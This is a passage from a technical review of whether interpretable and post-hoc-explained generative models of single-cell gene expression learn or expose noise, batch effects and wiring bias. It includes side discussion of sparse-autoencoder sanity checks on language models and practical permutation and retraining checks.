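| Boston | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston | SVM | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The iris value appears as 0.05 in a column of percentages, but it is probably a fraction (5%). If the average over at most 150 flowers were 0.05%, no flower could have a share of 25% or more, yet Laugel and colleagues report further results for flowers with shares that high. The shares vary widely within most data sets. For recidivism, the standard deviation is 30.8 percentage points, so some defendants have hardly any unjustified points nearby and others have many.

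The next test applied three existing counterfactual methods to instances with a share of at least 25%, where a random point of the other class in the ball would be justified at most 75% of the time. The methods fell below that ceiling on the iris data, with 63% to 70% of their counterfactuals justified, and exceeded it on the Boston and recidivism data, with 84% to 100%. The pockets are therefore common, but the methods often avoid them on the more realistic data, even without access to the training set.

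This test would not detect a classifier that has fitted noise. Laugel and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training instance, never produces an unjustified counterfactual. Yet this classifier reproduces every labelling error in its training data. If a clerk records one ill patient as healthy, the classifier labels the region around that patient "healthy", and a counterfactual from that region would be badly misleading. It would still count as justified, because the mislabelled patient is a training instance and the classifier reproduces the recorded label. Laugel and colleagues write that the link between connectedness and overfitting is not obvious. An unjustified counterfactual may also be correct, since a good classifier can generalise to regions without training data.

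Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing the effect of overfitting in a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. They trained an SVM on the iris data with a regularisation parameter of 50. They call this strong regularisation, but in the usual convention for SVMs a high value makes the classifier follow the training points more closely. The SVM's accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for one with default settings, and 17.8% of its counterfactuals had no connection to the training data. They don't report this percentage for the default SVM, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from overfitting.

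In all these experiments the explanation is right about the classifier, which does put the counterfactual in another class. Any error is in the model. Treppner and colleagues extend the result from classifiers to generators and from regions without data to noise. The extension to noise needs other evidence, but the extension to generators is reasonable, because a decoder produces a cell for every latent value, including values far from those of any real cell. An analyst who changes one latent variable step by step may therefore be identifying genes from generated cells that no data support.

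### Models that depend on the background

A generator can also concentrate on variation that is real but irrelevant to the analyst. If the subject of a picture and its background are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum of two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_{\text{subject}}) + \log p(x_{\text{background}}).$$

The background often has many more pixels, so it can dominate the sum. The same can happen with genes. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 genes in a table distinguish the cell types. A model that predicts each of the other 1,950 genes better by 0.01 nats gains 19.5 nats per cell. A second model that improves only on the 50 marker genes would need to gain 0.39 nats on each to match it. An analyst who ranks models by likelihood could easily choose the one that learned less about cell types.

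Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that image generators trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind they were trained on. In 2019, Ren and colleagues attributed failures of this sort to the background of the images. For a generator trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the likelihood depended heavily on how many pixels were black. The ground truth in these comparisons is simply the data set each picture came from. The experiments concern the model's likelihoods and involve no explanation method.

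Likelihood has a similar bias for count data. Treppner and colleagues suggest quantifying how well a generative model supports a particular observation. Under a perfect model of genes with Poisson counts, a cell with few captured molecules, where every gene has a mean count of 0.1, has an average log-likelihood of about −0.33 nats per gene. A well-measured cell, where every gene has a mean count of 3, averages about −1.93. The poorly measured cell gets the higher likelihood because zeros are easy to predict, although the model describes both cells equally well.

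Kauffmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that image models trained without labels often rely on spurious features, which they discovered using post-hoc explanations. They examined models for representing images and for detecting anomalies, including applications in medicine and industrial inspection, and found that performance fell when the data changed in plausible ways. As with the husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow, the explanations accurately described flawed models.

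A generator may also misrepresent the data for reasons unrelated to noise. Treppner and colleagues warn that some deep generative models have difficulty with genes that are nearly silent in some cells and active in others. If a gene has a count of 0 in half the cells and 6 in the rest, a model might generate many cells with a count of 3, which never occurs in the data. A faithful explanation of those generated cells could still describe a state that does not exist.

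### Explanations that miss what the model uses

An explanation can be wrong even when the model has learned the right thing. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) tests six attribution methods on time-series classifiers. The artificial series contain slow waves with two short bursts of faster oscillation. The classifier has to decide whether the sum of the two bursts' frequencies exceeds a threshold, so we know that the bursts are the parts of each series that matter.

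To score an explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the time steps it ranked highest with random values and measured the relative drop in the classifier's score $S$:

$$\frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)},$$

where $X$ is the original series and $\bar X$ the altered one. If the predicted probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop is 0.67. DeepSHAP, a method that combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, achieved an average drop of 0.66 when they replaced its top 15% of time steps. This average hides large differences. In two of their four example series, the selected steps clustered in the bursts and replacing them had a strong effect. In the other two, the steps were scattered over the whole series and replacing them hardly changed the output.

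The scattered explanations probably missed what the classifier used. But the drop also depends on how close a series lies to the decision boundary, since a very confident classifier's output may barely change when the series is altered. When Wei and colleagues trained a classifier so that its confidence reflected the distance from the boundary, all the methods looked more robust, though their ranking stayed the same, so part of the apparent failure was due to the classifier.

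They also added random noise to the artificial series at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, so the signal had 100, about 32 and 10 times the power of the noise. They trained new classifiers at each level. The table shows how much the output dropped when they replaced the most relevant steps, averaged over the noise-free data and the three noise levels. The scores are scaled so that the worst of the six methods gets 0 and the best gets 1.

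| Method | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the inputs, did best on all three kinds of network. DeepLIFT's score depended heavily on the network. This matters for gene expression because Choi and colleagues used DeepLIFT as part of their gold standard for siVAE.

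These results rank the methods but do not measure how much noise harms an explanation, because the relative scores would be the same if noise had halved the drop for every method. Each noise level also had its own newly trained classifier, so the noise could have altered the model, the explanation or both. An experiment to isolate the explanation would keep the classifier fixed and check that its predictions still depended on the bursts. The clearest evidence of an error in the explanation alone is therefore DeepSHAP's uneven performance on series without added noise. These results are for classifiers, and a decoder with thousands of outputs may behave differently.

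Measures of robustness can mislead. One of Wei and colleagues' measures gives a high score to methods whose drops are similar across series. KernelSHAP scored 0.97 on it for the convolutional network because its drops were consistently close to zero. Laugel and colleagues make a related point about stability, the requirement that similar inputs receive similar explanations. A method that gives the same wrong explanation for every input would be perfectly stable.

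### Correlations created by removing noise

Studies of gene expression provide more direct evidence about noise. In *Bayesian inference of the gene expression states of single cells*, Breda, Zavolan and van Nimwegen (2019) compared ways of estimating a cell's true gene activity from noisy counts. They concluded that every method except their own, Sanity, severely distorted the data. They attributed part of this distortion to combining noise removal with compression to a few dimensions, which makes unrelated genes appear co-expressed. Treppner and colleagues count scVI among the affected methods and warn that LDVAE might identify incorrect gene programs for the same reason.

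A linear decoder shows how the compression does this. Suppose genes A and B are independent, but chance gives them small loadings of 0.05 and 0.04 on a single latent variable $z$. With a noise variance of 1, the fitted model implies a correlation of only about 0.002 between the two genes' measurements, which is almost correct. But the denoised values are $0.05z$ and $0.04z$, and their correlation is exactly 1. For more latent variables, the correlation between denoised values is

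$$\frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert\, \lVert w_B \rVert},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the genes' lists of loadings. The formula depends only on the directions of the two lists, so tiny loadings count as much as large ones. If the loadings of unrelated genes point in random directions, 46% of gene pairs have a correlation stronger than 0.75 in either direction with two latent variables. With ten, the share falls to about 0.8%, but that is still some 16,000 pairs in a table of 2,000 genes.

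In this example, the analyst creates the artifact by calculating correlations from the decoder's averages instead of from complete synthetic measurements, which include the noise. There is little wrong with the model itself. The log-linear method of Hess and colleagues uses synthetic measurements and so avoids this particular error.

Breda and colleagues also found that many methods make gene activity correlate with the total number of molecules counted in a cell, which is another source of false co-expression. If two otherwise unrelated genes each have a correlation of 0.9 with the total, they have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. This error is already in the estimated expression values, so an explanation that reports them faithfully will repeat it.

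Many methods also wrongly rank the least active genes as the most variable. The relative spread of a Poisson count with mean $m$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is about 3.2 for a gene with a mean of 0.1 and 0.32 for one with a mean of 10, even if neither gene's true activity varies. An analyst who selects the most variable genes without correcting for this may fill the table with noise before training begins.

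It is difficult to show that a correlation in real cells is false. Silkwood, Dollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging gene correlations in single cell transcriptomic data*, point out that analysts can't simply derive the correlations expected by chance from data whose true biological variation is unknown. Breda and colleagues' comparison on real cells therefore depends on how well Sanity, which they developed, models the noise.

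Simulations avoid this problem. Andrews and Hemberg (2019), in *False signals induced by single-cell imputation*, tested six methods that fill in missing counts or smooth noisy ones. One of them, dca, is an autoencoder that models counts with a zero-inflated negative binomial distribution, an option that scVI also offers. Andrews and Hemberg simulated ten tables, each with 1,000 cells of two types and 500 genes. Half the genes differed tenfold between the types, and the other half varied independently. Any correlation involving an independent gene was therefore false, and 93,625 of the 124,750 possible pairs included at least one such gene.

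MAGIC, which averages similar cells, and dca both produced false correlations above 0.75 at all levels of gene activity. SAVER, which uses a statistical model of the counts, strengthened real correlations between weakly active genes without creating false ones. However, the simulation favoured SAVER because the data followed the kind of distribution SAVER assumes. Enlarging dca's hidden layer slightly reduced its false correlations, which fits the effect of adding latent variables in the linear example.

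This is the best evidence here of noise misleading both a model and the conclusions drawn from it, because the genes are known to be independent by design. But noise may not be the only cause. Andrews and Hemberg suspect that imputation amplifies small errors in the correction for sequencing depth. If a few very active genes raise the total count in one cell type, dividing by the total lowers the values of all the other genes in those cells, so independent genes appear to vary together.

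They then simulated 60 more varied tables and looked for genes that differed between groups of cells. MAGIC and knn-smooth, another averaging method, found more of the real differences but also many false ones, and dca fell between these two methods and the more cautious ones. The raw data generally gave a better balance of true and false results than the imputed data. An analyst could find as many additional genes with fewer errors by relaxing the significance threshold on the raw data.

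A test on real mouse cells gave a similar result. Andrews and Hemberg took two similar cell types and shuffled the genes that differed little between them. This removed any remaining signal, so the ground truth for those genes was known. Imputation with MAGIC, knn-smooth and dca then produced many false differences.

They also compared measurements of six mouse tissues from two procedures. Every imputation method made the marker genes of cell types less reproducible between the procedures, although keeping only large and highly significant effects reduced this loss. Real structure should appear under both procedures, so the loss of agreement suggests that imputation strengthened patterns specific to one of them. The comparison includes technical noise as well as sampling noise, but nobody knows the complete list of true markers in these tissues.

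In Hess and colleagues' larger simulations, their log-linear method selected a few noise genes from a trained VAE, which may be another case in which noise affected both the model and its explanation. We can estimate whether the selection step alone could have caused this. If the synthetic data contained no association between the noise genes and anything else, the highest $G^2$ among 968 of them would be about 16 by chance when a gene is already on the list. A gene strongly related to a latent variable can easily score in the hundreds. The VAE therefore more likely learned associations for these noise genes, which the method reported correctly, unless the remaining informative genes also had very low scores.

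### Artifacts from batch correction

Attempts to remove technical noise can introduce artifacts. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Melsted, 2025) compared eight widely used methods, including scVI, by how much they changed the distances between individual cells and the relations between clusters. scVI was one of three methods that performed poorly and often altered the data considerably. Four others introduced smaller but detectable artifacts, and only Harmony did well in all the tests.

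A large change in distances is not necessarily an error for scVI, because the model replaces thousands of counts with about ten latent variables and would change the distances even without any batches. Some of that change may be the intended removal of counting noise. But an analyst can't assume that a latent variable is biological just because the model received batch labels. If the correction has moved two cell types closer together or split one in two, a post-hoc method will faithfully describe the altered arrangement. Melsted recommends only Harmony for batch correction, but Harmony just adjusts an existing low-dimensional representation of the cells and has no decoder that an analyst could interpret or use to generate new cells.

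## Whether built-in interpretability protects against artifacts

Treppner and colleagues list noise as a risk of post-hoc methods. This is a reason to prefer built-in methods only if their constraints keep out some of the noise or make it easier to recognise.

### How much noise a constraint keeps out

In the earlier table of pure noise, with 500 cells and 2,000 genes, the first component had a sample variance of 9 instead of 1. Suppose that a mask like VEGA's lets a latent variable affect only the 50 genes of one pathway. The search then covers 50 dimensions instead of 2,000, and the largest variance it finds by chance is about

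$$\left(1+\sqrt{50/500}\right)^2 \approx 1.73.$$

Fitting this direction raises the log-likelihood of the training cells by 0.09 nats per cell, compared with 2.9 for the unrestricted component. For a single latent variable, the mask therefore reduces the gain in log-likelihood from fitting noise by a factor of about 30. The gains add up over hundreds of pathways, but the same number of unrestricted latent variables would raise the log-likelihood far more.

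LDVAE's linear decoder does not protect against the false component, because its loading matrix can represent that component exactly. The decoder excludes only nonlinear noise patterns.

A mask also affects which latent variables represent a batch effect. In the earlier two-day example, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations per gene adds about 8 to the variance along one direction through all 2,000 genes, but only about 0.2 within a pathway of 50 genes. So VEGA would probably represent most of the shift with the unnamed latent variables that connect to every gene. This helps because a strong unnamed variable is an obvious thing to investigate.

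Other technical effects are concentrated in genes that form a pathway, such as the stress genes that respond to the enzymes used to separate tissue. If the enzymes raise 50 such genes by one standard deviation in half of the cells, they add 12.5 to the variance within that pathway, and VEGA's stress-response variable will capture it. The label correctly identifies the genes but doesn't show that the laboratory caused the response. If the patients' samples took longer to process than the healthy volunteers' samples, a biologist could easily report that the disease activates the stress response, and the variable's name would make that error more credible.

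Readable parameters help an analyst find some errors. When a strange gene has a large loading in LDVAE, the cause must lie in the model or the data, because the loadings come directly from the decoder. With a post-hoc explanation, the explanation method could also be the cause. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to avoid one such error. Many attribution methods remove a word and measure the effect, which can give a language model an input unlike anything in its training data. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so a missing word is a normal input for it. This makes the explanation more reliable, but it doesn't stop the model from learning noise.

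The freedom to choose any model also carries a risk, because an analyst who compares 100 almost equally good models on the same held-out cells will pick the winner partly by luck. Users of built-in methods run the same risk when they try many masks or penalty strengths, though they usually have fewer models to choose from.

### Pathways replaced by random genes

The mask calculation gives the same result for any 50 genes, whether or not they belong to a pathway. This suggests that sparsity rather than biological knowledge keeps out the noise. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested a similar idea on 15 published networks that use pathway databases. They replaced the pathway links with random ones, kept the number of connections the same, and ran both versions of each network 20 times.

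All 15 networks are predictive, and the table shows five of them. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The C index is the equivalent for survival times.

| Network | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Cancer state | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
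| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| AutoSurv | Cancer survival | C index | 0.734 | 0.732 |

The random version was significantly better for three networks, including PathDNN and DeepKEGG, though the differences are tiny. Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference for the other 12. They repeated the test with 30 different random wirings for five networks that train quickly and got similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular random wiring. They also tried removing between 60% and 99% of the connections. Removing the proportion implied by the pathway databases was never significantly better than removing the best alternative proportion, and for two networks it was significantly worse.

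*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023) reports the same result for a network that predicts inflammatory bowel disease. Only a third of the genes in that study were linked to any pathway in the database, which may be one reason the real pathways didn't help.

Real biological knowledge has improved older methods that do not use deep networks. *NetNorM* (2017) uses a gene network to process mutation data before predicting cancer survival. The real network did better than all ten shuffled versions for melanoma and better than eight of the ten for lung cancer. In *Pathprinting* (2013), which summarises expression data by gene set, real gene sets also did better than random sets of the same size. There is little sign, however, that biological knowledge improves the predictions of current pathway-wired deep networks.

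This weakens the argument that prior knowledge excludes implausible factors. After the links are randomised, a unit labelled "interferon signalling" receives its input from arbitrary genes, yet the network predicts about as well as before. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a unit represents the pathway it is named after.

Caranzano and colleagues also compared which input genes the two versions relied on. Of the top 100 features, 21 had a known link to tumours in the real DeepKEGG and 20 in the random version. For two other networks, the gene rankings of the real and random versions had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that random networks identify disease genes about as well as real ones. But this test covers only the input genes, not the hidden pathway units, which are the reason for using pathways. The correlations are also hard to judge without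 knowing how well two training runs of the same network agree.

Caranzano and colleagues scored AutoSurv on survival prediction, so although it contains a VAE, the result may not carry over to a generative decoder like the one Seninge and colleagues built for VEGA. The equivalent test would be to shuffle VEGA's mask, retrain the model, and compare its held-out likelihood and separation of cell types with the original model's. The best evidence that the right pathways matter in a generative model still comes from expiMap, whose developers removed five relevant pathways but did not replace them with random ones.

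### Importance scores that come from the wiring

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) measured how much two training runs of the same network agree. It mainly studied P-NET, which uses mutation data from 1,013 patients to predict whether prostate cancer has spread. P-NET's units stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. P-NET has built-in interpretability, but its developers used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method, to find out which units matter, so it has the weaknesses of both approaches.

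Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times with new random starting weights. The retrained networks all predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but others changed considerably. In the last two layers, the unit that ranked first in the original network usually ranked second in the retrained ones. A similar network called DTox was much less stable. The correlation between two runs' importance scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so two runs could rank the units in almost opposite order.

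They then trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data:

- In the first, every input perfectly predicted the answer. All inputs were equally informative, so any difference in importance between units had to come from the wiring.
- In the second, they shuffled the patients' labels, which left nothing real to learn, and the AUC on test data fell to about 0.5.

In both cases, certain units had high scores in run after run. The scores from shuffled labels were about as large as those from real labels, and the two correlated at 0.48. Units that receive information from many others, directly or indirectly, tended to score highest. P-NET already adjusts for the number of direct connections, but this doesn't remove the bias, which depends on paths through the whole network.

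To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny compared each unit's score with its score under shuffled labels. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, still scored far above this background, while TP53, a well-known cancer gene with many functions, scored below it. TP53 could still be relevant, since a gene can be both well connected and important.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict the spread of four cancers. Correlations between the cancers' importance scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They interpret this reduction as the removal of bias, but some of the original agreement may have been real, because cancers share mechanisms. The high scores under shuffled labels are stronger evidence of bias, because shuffling removes any real link between the labels and the biology.

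VEGA has only one layer of pathway variables, but it could have a similar bias towards large pathways. In the table of pure noise, a pathway of 200 genes would reach a variance of about 2.7 by chance, compared with 1.73 for a pathway of 50.

Of the 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly to check its interpretations, and only one other had been checked with shuffled labels.

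### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Post-hoc methods can also produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing about language, except in one version, which kept the trained word representations.

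Heap and colleagues scored the features automatically, testing 100 from each autoencoder. A second language model generates an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. Given texts with some words marked, the model then predicts from the explanation alone whether those words activate the feature. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave a word a new random representation each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

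The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received. A feature that responds to a single word is very easy to explain, and the autoencoders found many of these in the random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, which suggests that the trained models' later layers have more abstract features. The result shows that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned features. Heap and colleagues make clear that it does not show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

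Other researchers responded in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title refers to a study of a dead salmon that cast doubt on much of brain imaging. Several commenters blamed the scoring procedure rather than the autoencoders. One noted that Anthropic had already tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-word features, and that most of the remaining features made little sense to people. The same commenter had found a feature in a trained model that tracks a word's position in the text, and wouldn't expect to find it in a random one. These replies are a good defence of careful work with individual features, but they don't help an analyst who relies on the automatic score to sort through tens of thousands of them.

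A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about the autoencoders themselves. It tested four types on artificial activation vectors with 100 entries, built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

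Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, with parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72).

This test is less damaging than it sounds, because the other parts of the autoencoder were still trained. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to that starting direction, so a "random" feature could still move far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real one.

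### Explanations as a way to find artifacts

Post-hoc methods have also uncovered artifacts that were not visible in performance scores, as with the husky classifier that detected snow and the image models that Kauffmann and colleagues examined. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used DeepLIFT scores to find the wiring bias in P-NET, which was not apparent from its prediction accuracy. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (2026) recommends interpretability in computational biology partly as a way to judge whether a good benchmark score comes from fitting artifacts in the data.

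That a model may have learned noise is therefore also a reason to use post-hoc methods, including on the parts of a model with built-in interpretability that can't be read directly, such as LDVAE's encoder. But someone still has to recognise the artifact, which is usually harder in a list of genes than in a photograph.

### Checks for both routes

Most checks for artifacts work with either kind of interpretability.

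| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting the data | Patterns that arise by chance | Batch effects, unless the analyst permutes within batches |
| Retraining with new seeds | Results that depend on the starting weights | Chance patterns in the training cells, batch effects and wiring bias |
| Explaining an untrained model | Patterns due to the network's design or the explanation method | Any noise learned during training |
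| Planting known factors | Real signals that the model or method overlooks or distorts | Problems that the simulation leaves out |
| Using another laboratory's data | Noise specific to one laboratory | Technical noise common to both, and wiring bias |
| Experiments | Patterns with no biological cause | Effects outside the conditions tested |

#### A permutation test on one loading

Suppose that a latent variable is +1 in six cells and −1 in six others, and that an analyst wants to know whether a gene's loading on it could be due to chance. The laboratory processed half of the cells on Monday and half on Tuesday. These are the gene's made-up expression values:

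| | Latent variable +1 | Latent variable −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

The values add up to 52 in the first group and 26 in the second, so the loading, which is the slope of expression on the latent variable, is (52 − 26) / 12 ≈ 2.17.

If the gene had nothing to do with the latent variable, any six of the 12 values could have ended up in the first group. Of the 924 ways to choose them, 38 give a loading at least as far from zero as 2.17, so the p-value is 38/924 ≈ 0.04. This suggests the loading is not due to chance.

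However, most of the cells in the first group come from Monday, when all the values were higher. To account for this, the analyst can shuffle the values only among cells from the same day. This allows 36 distinct arrangements, with an average loading of 2.0. The real loading is only 0.17 above this average, and 30 of the 36 arrangements are at least as far from it, which gives a p-value of 0.83. Nearly all of the loading comes from the difference between the two days. The test can't show whether that difference is technical, since the laboratory may have processed mostly patients' cells on Monday.

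Larger tables have too many arrangements to list, so the analyst draws random ones. If $b$ of 999 random shuffles give a loading at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001, which about two of 2,000 unrelated genes would reach by chance. Testing every gene requires more shuffles or a correction for multiple tests.

#### Why the test is expensive

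The example assumes that the model inferred the latent values without using the gene. Normally, the gene is part of the training data and helps to determine the latent values, which inflates its loading, so the analyst has to retrain the model after every shuffle. Treppner and colleagues call permutation effective but "very time-consuming", and explain that there is no quick formula for how strongly latent and observed variables depend on each other by chance. Both LDVAE and their own log-linear method have this problem, so an analyst can read a loading exactly and still not know how large it must be to indicate more than chance.

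With 999 shuffles for each of 2,000 genes, the analyst would have to train about two million models, which would take 38 years on one computer at ten minutes each. Shuffling all the genes at once requires only 999 models, or about a week, and shows how large the loadings get when no genes vary together. But it is less informative about a single gene in a table where other genes have real structure.

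An option that needs less computation is to divide the genes into ten blocks and train ten models, each without one block. The analyst can then test each gene against latent values that it didn't influence, and further shuffles need no retraining. At ten minutes per model, training takes less than two hours. However, the latent variables of the ten models may not match, because of the rotation problem. VEGA's named variables would be easier to match than LDVAE's, which is a practical advantage of a mask.

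#### Stable results that are still wrong

Agreement between seeds can be misleading. The P-NET runs with shuffled labels agreed with each other although there was nothing to learn. Similarly, a linear VAE trained repeatedly on the 500 cells of pure noise would find the same false component each time, because that component is a fixed property of those cells.

To detect chance patterns, the analyst should vary the cells as well as the seed. Suppose we split the 500 cells into random halves and fit a first component to each. In pure noise, the two components would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02. For a real factor that adds a variance of 4, the expected cosine is about 0.17, which is small but clearly above chance. For the two-day batch effect, the expected cosine is about 0.44, because both halves contain cells from both days. The analyst has to split the cells by day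 to expose this effect.

#### Planted factors and new data

The analyst should check that the model can find a signal of the expected size before trusting a negative result. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025) describes such a test of P-NET on simulated data. P-NET had trouble detecting planted signals when samples were few, the signal was weak or the informative features were mostly zeros. Extreme sparsity hid even strong signals from both P-NET and a conventional random forest.

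An analyst can also plant a factor in a real gene table, for example by randomly deleting half of the counted molecules for 50 genes in half of the cells. This keeps most of the real noise and batch effects, which simulations tend to simplify. The same method can test VEGA's pathway names. If the analyst plants a purely technical change and a named pathway responds, similar technical changes in the real data could explain that pathway's other results.

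Data sets with known treatments serve a similar purpose. *PAUSE* (2023) presents an attribution method for pmVAE, the generative model with a separate module for each pathway. Its benchmarks use cells exposed to interferon-β, gut infections or antibodies that activate T cells, so researchers know which response the method should find.

Checking results against data from another laboratory helps rule out local technical noise, but results can also agree because of the model's wiring. This partly explains why P-NET's importance scores agreed even between different cancers. The 67% overlap between VEGA's top pathways in two blood-cell studies may have a similar cause, since both analyses used the same gene lists. Repeating the comparison with a shuffled mask would show how much overlap to expect from the wiring alone.

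*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) warns that researchers often argue that a model is plausible because its explanations agree with known biology. This agreement is even weaker evidence when the developers built that biology into the model, as with VEGA's interferon variable.

An experiment can test the cause directly. If a latent variable appears to represent interferon signalling, a biologist can block the interferon receptor in some of the cells and see whether the variable falls. To test the stress response, the biologist can separate some of the same tissue into cells at a low temperature, which should reduce a response caused by the enzymes. Treppner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very few studies of interpretable generative models had included rigorous experimental validation.
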